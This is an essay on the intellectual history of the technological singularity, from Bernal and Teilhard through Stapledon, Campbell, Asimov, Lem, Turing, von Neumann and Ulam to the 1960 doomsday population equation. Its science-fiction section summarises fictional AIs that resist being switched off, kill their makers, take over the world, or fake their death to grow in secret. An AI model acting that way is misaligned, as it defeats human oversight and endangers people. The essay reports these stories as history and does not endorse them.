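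Marx expected workers' rule to lead to a classless society, whereas Bernal expected it to produce another ruling class. Bernal gave little reason to think a workers' state would hand power to scientists, and the Soviet Union did nearly the opposite. In 1948 its government suppressed mainstream genetics, a decision Bernal defended.

Bernal's 1968 foreword briefly mentions computers, as devices for guidance and communications. I. J. Good had published his argument about self-improving machines three years earlier, but Bernal didn't connect computers with the superhuman minds he had imagined.

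SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* notes that the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the book's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), and Vinge listed *Star Maker* among the references of his 1993 essay. A chain of documented reading therefore runs from Butler through Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon to Vinge. This doesn't show that the idea of the singularity was passed down the same chain, since each writer changed the subject considerably and Vinge credited Good with the argument about machines.

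### Teilhard and the Omega Point

Teilhard de Chardin was a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who worked on the fossils of Peking man. His religious superiors distrusted his ideas about evolution and original sin, and refused him permission to publish his major works. He completed *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1938, but it came out only in 1955, after his death. *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay of January 1947, gives a shorter version of the argument.

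It begins with a contrast between humans and other animals. Before humans, evolution kept branching, and each branch specialised. Humans can reflect on their own thoughts, so they can plan, teach and cooperate, and they have stayed one species. They also inherit most of their knowledge through schools and libraries rather than genes, which lets it accumulate across generations.

Machines also build on earlier inventions, as the aeroplane does. Teilhard thought that all the machines on Earth were coming to form one network that sped up its own growth. He was already enthusiastic about electronic computers because they made thought faster. He even welcomed unemployment because he thought it freed people for research, which he expected to become humanity's main occupation.

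Teilhard then argued that because the Earth is round and its surface is limited, a growing population with better communications can't keep spreading out, so people encounter one another's ideas more and more. He also believed that consciousness rises with complexity, from simple matter through cells to brains, so he expected humanity to become more conscious as a whole as it became more tightly connected.

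He argued that such a process can't converge for ever, because "every cone has an apex". At the apex, which he called the Omega Point in the book, humanity would gain a single centre of reflection, much as a person has a self. He thought it might take several million years to reach, and that the law he had used to predict it would not be a guide to anything after it.

The early steps of Teilhard's argument are realistic, since shared knowledge does help people produce more knowledge. The last step fails because a cone has an apex by definition, which doesn't show that human history is shaped like a cone. Two curves can also approach each other for ever without meeting. The link between complexity and consciousness is almost as doubtful, because the evidence for it comes from animals with brains. Teilhard conceded that no superhuman centre of consciousness had yet appeared, although human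 society was already extremely complex.

Teilhard's best-known critic was Peter Medawar, a British biologist who had just won a Nobel Prize. In a 1961 review in the journal *Mind*, Medawar wrote that Teilhard could escape a charge of dishonesty only because he had first "taken great pains to deceive himself". Medawar mainly objected that Teilhard used words such as "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors but wrote as if they kept their scientific meanings. The objection applies to Teilhard's explanation of the power of thought, which had also puzzled Vernadsky. Teilhard supposed that there was a second, "psychic" kind of energy that increases with complexity, but he had no way to measure it.

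Theodosius Dobzhansky, a leading geneticist, defended Teilhard in *The Biology of Ultimate Concern* (1967). He thought readers should value Teilhard's book as a synthesis of science, metaphysics and religion. That may be the best way to read it, but Teilhard's preface asked people to read it "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", and Medawar judged it as one. Dobzhansky's defence supports the book as a vision of the world, but the Omega Point as a forecast still needs the kind of evidence Medawar was asking for.

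### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, wrote an admiring introduction, dated December 1958, to the English translation of Teilhard's book. The two men had met in Paris in 1946. Huxley wrote that they had followed parallel roads since their twenties, and that Teilhard was delighted by Huxley's remark that in modern scientific man, evolution was becoming conscious of itself. He added that Teilhard's writings and conversation had later helped him a good deal. Teilhard was therefore a documented influence on Huxley, though not the source of his basic view.

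Huxley had reservations too. He suggested that complexity might be necessary for mind without being its cause, and that Teilhard had paid too little attention to genetics and natural selection. He found the Omega Point unclear, and could not go along with Teilhard's attempt to reconcile evolution with the supernatural parts of Christianity.

Huxley set out his own programme in a short 1957 essay, *Transhumanism*. He compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of "the business of evolution", with no training and no right to refuse. He argued that people must therefore find out what they are capable of, as explorers had mapped the Earth. He suggested better education, beautiful towns and techniques for reaching spiritual peace, which he thought people might learn much as they learn dancing. He believed the species could then transcend itself as a whole, and he called this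 belief "transhumanism", a word the Canadian philosopher W. D. Lighthall had used in 1940.

The word "transhumanism" now covers far more radical ideas than Huxley's. His essay doesn't mention intelligent machines. He wanted "man remaining man" and hoped that all of humanity would advance together, whereas Bernal had wanted to put the human brain in a cylinder and expected most people to stay behind.

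Huxley was a lifelong eugenist, and this is evident in the essay when he says that society should aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity" and needs a policy to control population growth. He wrote more openly about eugenics in a 1946 pamphlet on the purpose of UNESCO. He accepted that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but wanted UNESCO to study eugenics so that the public might come to consider it. In the future he forecast, experts would therefore decide which human qualities to encourage. His plan for the species depended on everyone else accepting their judgment, but he never explained why they should.

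None of these schemes had a fast way to repeat the improvement. Haldane's selected children have to grow up before anyone can judge their talents, so a century allows only about four or five rounds of selection. Bernal's people wait at least sixty years for their operation and then have to learn to use their new organs. Teilhard's network of machines speeds up its own growth, but people still do the inventing. Nobody in this group considered a machine that could do its designers' work and so produce a successor without waiting for a person to grow up.

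### From Teilhard to Tipler, and perhaps to Kurzweil

The physicist Frank Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard. He and the cosmologist John Barrow discussed Teilhard in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), and Tipler set out his own theory in full in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

Tipler assumed that the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. By then, life would have spread everywhere and could steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. This would create temperature differences that life could use as a source of energy, which would grow without limit as the end approached. Computers could therefore run faster and faster and complete infinitely many computations before time ran out, much as infinitely many doublings fit into four years in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Tipler believed that these computers would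 simulate everyone who had ever lived, which would achieve Fedorov's common task.

This is a singularity in the physicist's sense, with a true infinity at a finite date. But in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they have no good evidence that the expansion will reverse. Tipler later proposed that future life would reverse it, but this assumes the intervention that his theory needs.

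Vinge's 1993 essay lists Barrow and Tipler's book among its references, so he had at least one source that discussed Teilhard. The case for a direct link between Teilhard and Ray Kurzweil is weaker. A footnote in Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) mentions "a possible direct historical link" between Teilhard and believers in the singularity. It refers to a 2021 book by the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn but gives no example of Kurzweil reading or quoting Teilhard.

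Kurzweil's history of the universe is strikingly similar. As Fisher and Severini describe it, it begins soon after the Big Bang and runs through chemistry, life, brains and technology toward ever greater order. In this account, human and machine intelligence merge in the mid-2040s, and intelligence then spreads to fill the universe. Kurzweil calls the singularity our "destiny", which is one reason critics describe his view as a religion.

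Kurzweil also differs from Teilhard in important ways. Teilhard expected minds to draw together over millions of years, whereas Kurzweil expects a merger with machines within decades, followed by expansion into space. Kurzweil based his timing on trends in microchips, and Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness would not have helped him with that. He could also have found a similar cosmic story in Huxley, who opened his 1957 essay by saying that the universe was becoming conscious of itself. On this evidence, Teilhard influenced Huxley and Tipler and was a precursor of Kurzweil. It is quite plausible that he also influenced Kurzweil indirectly, because Huxley's word and Tipler's Omega Point were both familiar to people who discussed the singularity by the time Kurzweil was writing.

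## Science fiction about machines and minds that outgrow humanity, 1930–1981

Haldane and Bernal could end their essays after describing an improved kind of person, but novelists had to decide what that person would do next. In several of their stories, an artificial mind starts designing a better one. The stories differ on how long this would take, what might stop it, and whether anyone else would survive.

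### Stapledon's giant brains

In *Last and First Men* (1930), the English novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon follows humanity through two billion years and eighteen species, of which ours is the first. The next two evolve naturally. The Third Men design the fourth, because some of them want a creature that is all intellect. They alter a human egg so that it grows into a brain twelve feet across with almost no body. This brain goes mad and dies after four years. Four centuries later they succeed with a brain that fills a concrete tower forty feet wide, with electric pumps in place of a heart.

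The artificial brain in Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) needs about sixty years to learn everything its makers know, and it becomes their ruler. After three thousand years it designs some ten thousand others on a better plan and has itself rebuilt as well. Stapledon therefore described recursive self-improvement 35 years before I. J. Good's famous paper, though in living tissue rather than computers.

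No explosion follows, and after another three thousand years the brains struggle to think of new lines of research. They know almost everything in detail but feel that they understand none of it. To describe this slowdown, Sandberg's growth equation would need a negative φ, which means that existing knowledge makes new knowledge harder to find.

The brains eventually decide that more brain tissue won't help. Without normal bodies or emotions, they can't feel why anyone would value love or art, and they come to see this as their worst limitation. They spend many thousands of years designing the Fifth Men, who have smaller brains and complete bodies. Arguments for an intelligence explosion usually treat intelligence as one quantity that a mind can keep increasing. Stapledon's brains, however, fail because they have great intellectual ability but can't feel why things matter, although his story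 doesn't show that real intelligence works this way.

Stapledon also considered whether people could switch such a mind off. When the brains order the slaughter of all useless animals, the Third Men rebel, thinking they need only cut the cables to the pumps. The brains arm their loyal servants and play for time until they have bred soldiers whom they control by telepathy. The soldiers kill nearly everyone, including the last of the servants. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of stories about computers, mentions a newspaper editorial that reassured nervous readers with the same assumption the rebels had made, that "one can always pull out the plug".

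*Star Maker* (1937) covers far more time, and its minds grow by joining together. The narrator's mind leaves his body on an English hillside and merges with minds from other planets. Over billions of years, whole worlds become single telepathic minds, these unite in turn, and finally a cosmic mind glimpses the being who made the universe. Vinge cited the book in 1993. Its minds are as far beyond ours as any in later writing about the singularity, but it gives no reason to expect such minds soon.

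### Campbell's machines that build better machines

Magazine writers replaced the living brains with machines. S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" appeared in *Weird Tales* in 1929. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such ideas, Wright extended the accelerating progress of his own time into a far future where machines no longer need people to service them, design their own offspring, and replace humanity. Wright wrote that people of the early twentieth century could no more have imagined this than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen a cathedral. His comparison is close to the idea of a prediction horizon and to Vinge's later comparison between chimpanzees and people.

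In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), which John W. Campbell published at 22, the process takes a few days. The story is set in 2538, when only two million people remain and machines do all the work. Aliens invade with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines spend a day building a new kind of brain, called F-1, in which they pool their knowledge. F-1 asks Roal, a human scientist, what he is thinking about, and he suggests that the energy in hydrogen might be released by making its proton and electron destroy each other.

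F-1 uses the idea to build F-2, which is smaller and far more powerful, but wrecks its own generators doing so. F-2 decides not to repair them, because "my type is better", and dissolves F-1. By then the rays have killed everyone but Roal and one colleague. Roal remarks that the last stage of evolution will be a machine made of pure force. By the next sunrise F-2 has built a power plant nearly 500 feet high and used it to make such a machine. This machine tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient, then tries to kill it, and F-2 destroys it with a beam from the plant. F-2 then makes a second one, which is friendly and sends the aliens home unharmed.

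Broderick (2012), a science-fiction writer, surveyed fiction that anticipated the singularity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers observed that very few of these works involve minds that repeatedly design better minds, and that Campbell's story perhaps comes closest. Chalmers says that humans designed the first of these systems, but in the story a machine called MX-3401 directs other machines in building F-1.

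The story looks like a sketch of the argument that Good (1966) later made. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities.

| Step in Good's argument | What happens in Campbell's story |
|---|---|
| A machine far surpasses people at all intellectual work | The machines know more, but Roal has both of the crucial ideas |
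| It can therefore design better machines than people can | Machines design F-1, F-2 and the beings of force |
| Better machines design still better ones, and intelligence explodes | The process stops after three steps |
| People benefit if the machine is docile enough | The first being of force attacks its maker, and the second is friendly |

Campbell's machines reason perfectly but slowly, and they need a human to guess the answer first. After Roal dies, nobody is left to suggest a fourth step. The steps don't get faster either. F-1 takes a day to build, F-2 apparently takes minutes, and the being of force takes most of a day and a night. F-2 tells the story 125,000 years later, when millions of these beings exist and none has built anything better. Campbell imagined machines designing their successors, but not that the process would sustain itself and speed up.

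He did see that a successor might turn on its maker. F-2 survives its first attempt to create one only because it still controls the power plant, which is stronger than the being it made. The second being tells F-2 that the failed attempt nearly destroyed everything.

Campbell came closer to the idea of deliberate self-improvement in "The Machine" (1935), which he wrote under the name Don A. Stuart. As *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts, the people of another planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. The machine eventually meets all their needs, and they grow stupid and helpless and begin to worship it. It leaves so that they can learn to look after themselves.

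Later writers imagined less benevolent machines. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Muehlhauser (2012) highlights D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one improves itself until it can take over the world. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program that spreads from computer to computer works out how to raise its own intelligence, then fakes its death so it can keep growing in secret.

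### Asimov's patient computers

Isaac Asimov's computers also design their successors, but slowly. His story "The Last Question" dates from 1956, when, as *Changing Natures* points out, scientists and engineers were beginning to think about centralising resources internationally. It opens in 2061 with Multivac, a computer miles long that adjusts and corrects itself because no person could do so quickly enough. Two tipsy technicians ask it how to reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe's usable energy, and it replies that it doesn't have enough data.

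People ask its successors the same question over the next ten trillion years. Eventually people stop helping to make these machines, and each Universal AC (short for "automatic computer") designs and builds the next. After the stars have died and the last human mind has merged with the computer, the computer works out the answer. Nobody is left to tell, so it carries out the solution, beginning with the words "Let there be light".

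Each Universal AC in Asimov's story lasts a million years or more because it needs that long to collect the data for a better one. Asimov had noticed that thinking faster would not remove the need to wait for data. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about ever faster AI researchers fails if those researchers spend most of their time waiting for observations.

Unlike F-1, Asimov's computers have no reason to resist being replaced, because each one's data and individuality pass into its successor. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

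Asimov had a doctorate in chemistry and was writing about exponential growth, yet he made the growth in the story far too slow. One character says that the human population doubles every ten years and has almost filled the galaxy, so it will fill a thousand galaxies within a century. That is right, but he then says that people will fill a million galaxies in a thousand years and the known universe in ten thousand. At that rate they would fill a million in 200 years, and the hundred billion that his companion mentions in about 370.

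### Clarke's children

Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) has the most abrupt transition of all these stories, and no machine causes it. Alien Overlords take charge of the Earth and bring peace and prosperity, but keep humans from traveling to the stars. After some generations, a few children begin to dream of other worlds and to move objects with their minds. The change soon spreads to young children everywhere. They stop being separate people and no longer care about their parents. They destroy the Earth as they join the Overmind, a vast intelligence without a body.

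The adults can't understand what is happening to their children, and know only that they will have no successors of their own kind. The Overlords are far more intelligent than people, but they can't understand it either, because their species lacks the hidden psychic power that made the change possible. Clarke never explains this power. The novel therefore conveys very well what it might be like to reach a prediction horizon, but gives no reason to expect one.

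Clarke knew Stapledon's work. Plokta's *Last and First Men/Last Men in London* quotes Clarke as writing that no other book had such an impact on his imagination. The Overmind resembles the group minds of *Star Maker*, though the children in Clarke's novel reach it in years rather than over ages.

### Lem on automated science and silent machines

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem approached the subject twice, first in the non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), which starts from the growth of science. The number of scientists had been growing exponentially, and Lem saw that this could not last. If one person in a thousand were a scientist, and the number of scientists doubled every 15 years while the total population stayed the same, everyone would be a scientist after 150 years. Well before then, science would have to slow down, perhaps just when civilisation depended on it most.

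Lem considered two ways out. One was to build machines that amplify intelligence as an excavator amplifies muscle power, an idea the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had proposed in the 1950s. The other was to automate the growth of useful knowledge. Evolution produces working organisms without any understanding of how they work, and Lem suggested that machines might "breed" theories from data in a similar way, without a scientist to think of each hypothesis.

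Good expected machines to take over research because they would be better at it. Lem's more modest reason was that there would not be enough people. On his argument, automation might only keep existing exponential growth from levelling off into a logistic curve. That would be a reason to build such machines even if they never became much cleverer than their makers.

Lem published part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. Prasad describes it as a novel about a military AI that increases its intelligence and rapidly approaches a singularity. The American military builds Golem to plan wars, but Golem loses interest in the task and lectures to scientists instead. In its first lecture, it tells them that humans are a by-product of evolution, which serves the genetic code rather than the creatures that carry it.

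In its last lecture, Golem talks about itself and explains that intelligence can't grow smoothly, because zones of silence separate one level from the next. To cross a zone, a mind must rebuild itself without knowing what it will become or whether it will survive. Golem then stops speaking, and the people around it never learn whether it has moved to a higher level, destroyed itself or merely chosen to end contact.

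Lem's machine therefore has its own prediction horizon. A mind that can't understand a more intelligent one may not know how to build it, so each attempt at improvement is a gamble. Lem gave no evidence that such barriers exist, but Good's argument is incomplete without a reason to rule them out.

Lem's ideas reached most English-speaking readers too late to shape the discussion. *Imaginary Magnitude*, the English volume that contains *Golem XIV*, came out in 1984, a year after Vinge introduced the term "singularity". A full English translation of *Summa Technologiae* took about fifty years to appear, and by then Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had already defined the debate. But language can't be the only reason *Summa Technologiae* was overlooked. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* reports that the book received little attention and that Lem was still lamenting this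 thirty years later, although Russian and German translations had appeared long before the English one.

### What scientists took from the stories

A remark by Good is the best evidence that any of this fiction reached scientists. Right after describing the intelligence explosion, he wrote that it was curious how seldom people made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one.

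Good had therefore read fiction about machines designing machines and saw his own argument in it. He may still have thought of the argument first. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 paper in which Good already expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine, and the 1962 essay discusses the selfish machine without citing any fiction. He might, however, have left the stories out because they would not have impressed his colleagues. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, a survey of the subject for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) wrote of the "bombastic pages" of the science-fiction magazines.

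People are also bad at remembering where they got an idea. Chalmers recalls that the intelligence explosion felt like his own discovery when he was a graduate student in the early 1990s. He now thinks he probably got it from others, since he had certainly come across a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses it. A scientist who read Campbell's story at fifteen might easily have forgotten it by forty. This makes forgotten influence plausible but doesn't establish it in any particular case. Muehlhauser writes that these ideas passed "from mind to mind" over many decades, but his timeline mostly shows who wrote what and when.

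On this evidence, Stapledon had a documented influence on Clarke and Vinge, and Good knew science fiction in general, but Campbell's 1932 story is a precursor with no documented influence. Campbell probably mattered more as an editor. He took over the magazine *Astounding* in 1937 and was still running it, as *Analog*, when he published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966.

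## Turing, von Neumann and the first use of the word, 1948–1958

Campbell was writing about machines that design better machines before anyone had built an electronic computer. After the war, Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two mathematicians who helped create computers, took up related questions. Turing argued that thinking machines would overtake people, and von Neumann worked out how a machine could build others as complicated as itself. But the word "singularity" comes from a report of a conversation about technology in general.

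### Turing's talk

In the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) challenged the common belief that nobody can make a machine that thinks. He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel of academics discussed each week's guest talk.

One objection came from Kurt Gödel's work in mathematical logic, which implies that any machine that never gives a wrong answer must leave some mathematical questions unanswered, including some that a mathematician could settle. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes, and that their ability to sometimes find an entirely new method makes this unavoidable. The proof doesn't apply to a machine that can also make mistakes.

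Turing proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. The teacher would know nothing about its inner workings, so that nobody could cheat by building in the answers. An engineer could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the teacher to repeat a lesson, but could not teach the machine.

Turing then considered what would follow if such machines were possible. Intellectuals would fear for their jobs, but he thought they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines, which would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

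Turing's machines learn but don't design better machines, so he was not describing an intelligence explosion. They could accumulate knowledge for longer than any person, but he gave no reason why each advance should come sooner than the last. He also didn't explain how machines cleverer than people would come to control them. Butler's machines gain power because people come to depend on them, which could be the explanation, but Turing only mentioned Butler's book. Turing's talk seems to have had little effect on later histories of the singularity. Vinge's 1993 essay, for example, goes straight from von Neumann to Good.

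### Machines that build machines

In *The general and logical theory of automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, von Neumann explained how machines could reproduce without becoming simpler, and how they could sometimes become more complex, as living things do through evolution. A machine tool is usually more complicated than the parts it makes, apparently because it needs both a plan of the product and the equipment to carry it out, so one might have expected each generation of machines to be simpler than the last.

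He took his starting point from Turing, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines. In 1936 Turing had described a universal computing machine, which can imitate any other computing machine if it receives a description of it. Von Neumann imagined a universal builder, which can construct any machine from a stock of parts if it receives a description. He added a copier and a control unit, and gave the whole machine a description of these three parts. It reproduces in three steps:

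1. The builder follows the description and makes a new builder, copier and control unit.
2. The copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. The control unit puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now reproduce in turn.

This avoids an apparent infinite regress. If the description had to cover the whole machine, it would include a description of itself, which would include another, and so on. Von Neumann's description covers only the three working parts, and the machine copies the description itself.

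Cells do something similar. They follow the instructions in their DNA to make proteins, and they copy the DNA when they divide. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. In an interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said that von Neumann had been right where the physicist Erwin Schrödinger was wrong. Schrödinger thought that chromosomes contained the means of carrying out their own instructions, but they contain only a description of those means.

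If a copying error changes the description, the next generation inherits the change. Most such errors would be useless or fatal, but a few might produce a more complex machine that could still reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or make something more complex. In lectures in Illinois in 1949, he said that above the threshold the process could become "explosive".

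Good would later use almost the same word in a different argument. Von Neumann's builder can make a better machine only if it receives a better description, which has to come from an engineer or, slowly, from random errors. Good's machine writes the better description itself. A more complex machine is also not necessarily more intelligent, and von Neumann did not say how fast the process would go. His theory does counter the claim that machines can never make anything more complicated than themselves.

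Von Neumann had only begun to develop automata theory when he died in February 1957. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) described the field as new and loosely defined, somewhere between logic, computer engineering and the study of nerves.

### Technology on a finite Earth

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent people to imagine America in 1980. Most of them described what the series called a "fabulous future", but The Free Press singles out von Neumann's article, *Can We Survive Technology?*, as different. In it, he argued that technology was running out of room.

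Since the eighteenth century, von Neumann wrote, people had gained cheaper energy, easier control of large operations and faster communications, each of which made the others more effective. But human habits and reaction times stayed much the same, so people used the extra speed mainly to do things on a larger scale, rather than to do the same things in less time. New territory and larger political units had absorbed the resulting strains. By the 1950s, the scale of these operations was close to the size of the Earth, so expansion could no longer absorb the strains of further acceleration.

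Von Neumann saw the effects of technological change first in war. He thought that by 1940 only Russia could suffer a major military defeat without collapsing, and that nuclear weapons had since left too little time for any plausible defence. He expected that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

Von Neumann also expected people to start changing the climate within a few decades. A microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over ice fields could make them absorb more sunlight and melt, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. He estimated that if the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. The last Ice Age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. A country that altered its own weather could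 therefore alter everyone else's, and he warned of "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". According to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, research on altering the weather was under way at the time, much of it in secret.

Von Neumann did not think banning dangerous technologies would work. Useful and harmful techniques depend on the same science, and attempts to keep military research separate from the rest succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also have to be worldwide, and any authority able to enforce it would already have solved the political problem. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote (quoted on organism.earth). He says in the closing lines (reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*) that people can't predict how new technology will change society, and that most first guesses are wrong. He could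 recommend only patience, flexibility and intelligence.

Computers are a small part of the essay. Von Neumann admired machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that made only a few errors a day or week, and he expected them to control factories and help with economic planning. He called progress in communicating information "explosive", but he treated these machines as tools and did not suggest they would outthink people.

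Like later writing about the singularity, von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?" describes accelerating change and doubts that its course can be predicted. He thought technology could keep speeding up, but worried about how much disruption the world could absorb. Some of his forecasts were much too optimistic, such as the suggestion that energy might be free within a few decades.

### Ulam's sentence

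Ulam (1958) recalled his 25 years of friendship with von Neumann in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society. He mentions one conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

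Ulam doesn't date the conversation or say which of them used the word "singularity". He puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence before, but not here. He may have remembered von Neumann's phrase or supplied his own, since he also borrowed terms from mathematics. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined.

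On 30 December 1957, almost eleven months after von Neumann died, Ulam sent a first draft of the obituary to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, and told him it was "written in haste" (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). The sentence about the singularity already had its final wording. The other metaphor was still "analytic prolongation", so Ulam was choosing at least that term himself. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

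Other parts of the obituary, together with the *Fortune* essay, make it likely that the conversation was about nuclear technology, war and the general speed of change. Just before the famous sentence, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that people might lose interest in abstract science and turn to entirely different things. After the Second World War, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. He also believed that nuclear energy would change society more than any earlier technological discovery. Ulam discusses the theory of automata thirty pages later but doesn't connect it with the singularity.

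### What "essential singularity" means in mathematics

Ulam's phrase also has a technical meaning in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. These numbers form a plane, so a point z can approach zero from any direction, including along the multiples of i, the square root of −1. The functions 1/z and exp(1/z), where exp is the exponential function, are both undefined at z = 0 but behave very differently nearby.

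| z | Size of 1/z | Size of exp(1/z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| −0.1 | 10 | about 0.000045 |
| −0.01 | 100 | about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1i | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01i | 100 | 1 |

As z approaches zero from any direction, the size of 1/z grows without limit. Mathematicians call this kind of singularity a pole, and multiplying the function by z removes it. Multiplying exp(1/z) by a power of z never removes its singularity, which is therefore called essential. Inside any circle around zero, however small, exp(1/z) takes every value except zero infinitely often. For example, it equals 5 whenever z = 1/(1.609… + 2πki), where k is any whole number, and these points approach zero as k grows.

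Nothing shows that Ulam or von Neumann meant "essential singularity" in the technical sense, and "essential" may only have meant "fundamental". In the technical sense, the phrase could be read as a claim about unpredictability, since a tiny change in z near zero can produce almost any value of exp(1/z). But the comparison doesn't fit very well. History can approach a date only from the past, and as z rises toward zero from below, exp(1/z) shrinks smoothly to zero. The function also has ordinary values for z above zero, so it does continue past the singularity. The technical sense doesn't match hyperbolic growth either, because a curve such as 20/(20 − t) has a pole rather than an essential singularity.

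### From a recollection to a definition

When Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in 1993, he called it a paraphrase of von Neumann and did not think it referred to a superhuman mind. But he also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though Ulam had not said that the word was von Neumann's own.

Two later accounts are less careful. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* introduces a shortened version of Ulam's sentence with the words "Here's what he said". EBSCO's *Technological singularity* dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, the year after he died.

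Some writers also credit von Neumann with a more explicit definition of the singularity, as the moment beyond which technological progress "will become incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". In 2012 Danaylov called this his "alleged" definition. Socrates (2025), in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, published on the same website, called it his "own working definition". Mucci, in *What is the technological singularity?*, an introduction for IBM, attributes the idea to him in almost the same words. None of them names a text by von Neumann that contains the definition, and it appears in neither Ulam's obituary nor the *Fortune* essay, so there is no good reason to treat it as his.

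Socrates also credits von Neumann with the idea that machine intelligence may evolve far beyond its creators. Von Neumann may have believed this, but Ulam's sentence is no evidence that he did. Turing said something much closer to it in 1951.

Von Neumann's reputation probably helped make the sentence a founding text. Transpolitica introduces it by recalling that *Time* magazine had credited him with "the best brain in the world", and argues that his opinion therefore deserves attention. The sentence also contains the word "singularity", which Turing's talk does not. But it is uncertain whether the sentence influenced Vinge's choice of that word. Vinge introduced the term in 1983, and although he quoted Ulam in 1993, that doesn't show he had read Ulam by 1983.

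## Equations that predict infinite growth, from 1960 to November 2026

Ulam reported an approaching singularity but gave no equation for it. Two years later, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published an equation with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, though it described human population rather than technological progress. *Doomsday* (1960), their paper in the journal *Science*, calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, and called this an "interesting singularity". "Singularity" is an ordinary mathematical term, and nothing suggests that the three had read Ulam.

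### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it gets crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve and level off at a maximum. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people were different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions, which find better ways to grow food and avoid danger. In game theory terms, people stop competing with one another and act as a single player against nature.

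If so, the growth rate per person should rise with the number of people. The simplest equation for this is

dN/dt = aN¹⁺ᵐ

where N is the population, a is a positive constant, and m describes how strongly numbers help growth. This is Sandberg's growth equation with φ equal to 1 + m. To solve it, look at N⁻ᵐ, which shrinks as the population grows. Its rate of change is

d(N⁻ᵐ)/dt = −mN⁻ᵐ⁻¹ × dN/dt = −mN⁻ᵐ⁻¹ × aN¹⁺ᵐ = −ma

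The powers of N cancel, so N⁻ᵐ falls at a constant rate and must reach zero on some definite date, t₀. At that date N is infinite. Before it, N⁻ᵐ = ma(t₀ − t), which rearranges to

N = K/(t₀ − t)ᵏ

where k is 1/m and K combines the other constants.

The three authors fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the population doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. (The paper puts the doubling time at 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own formula gives slightly over 0.5.)

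| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

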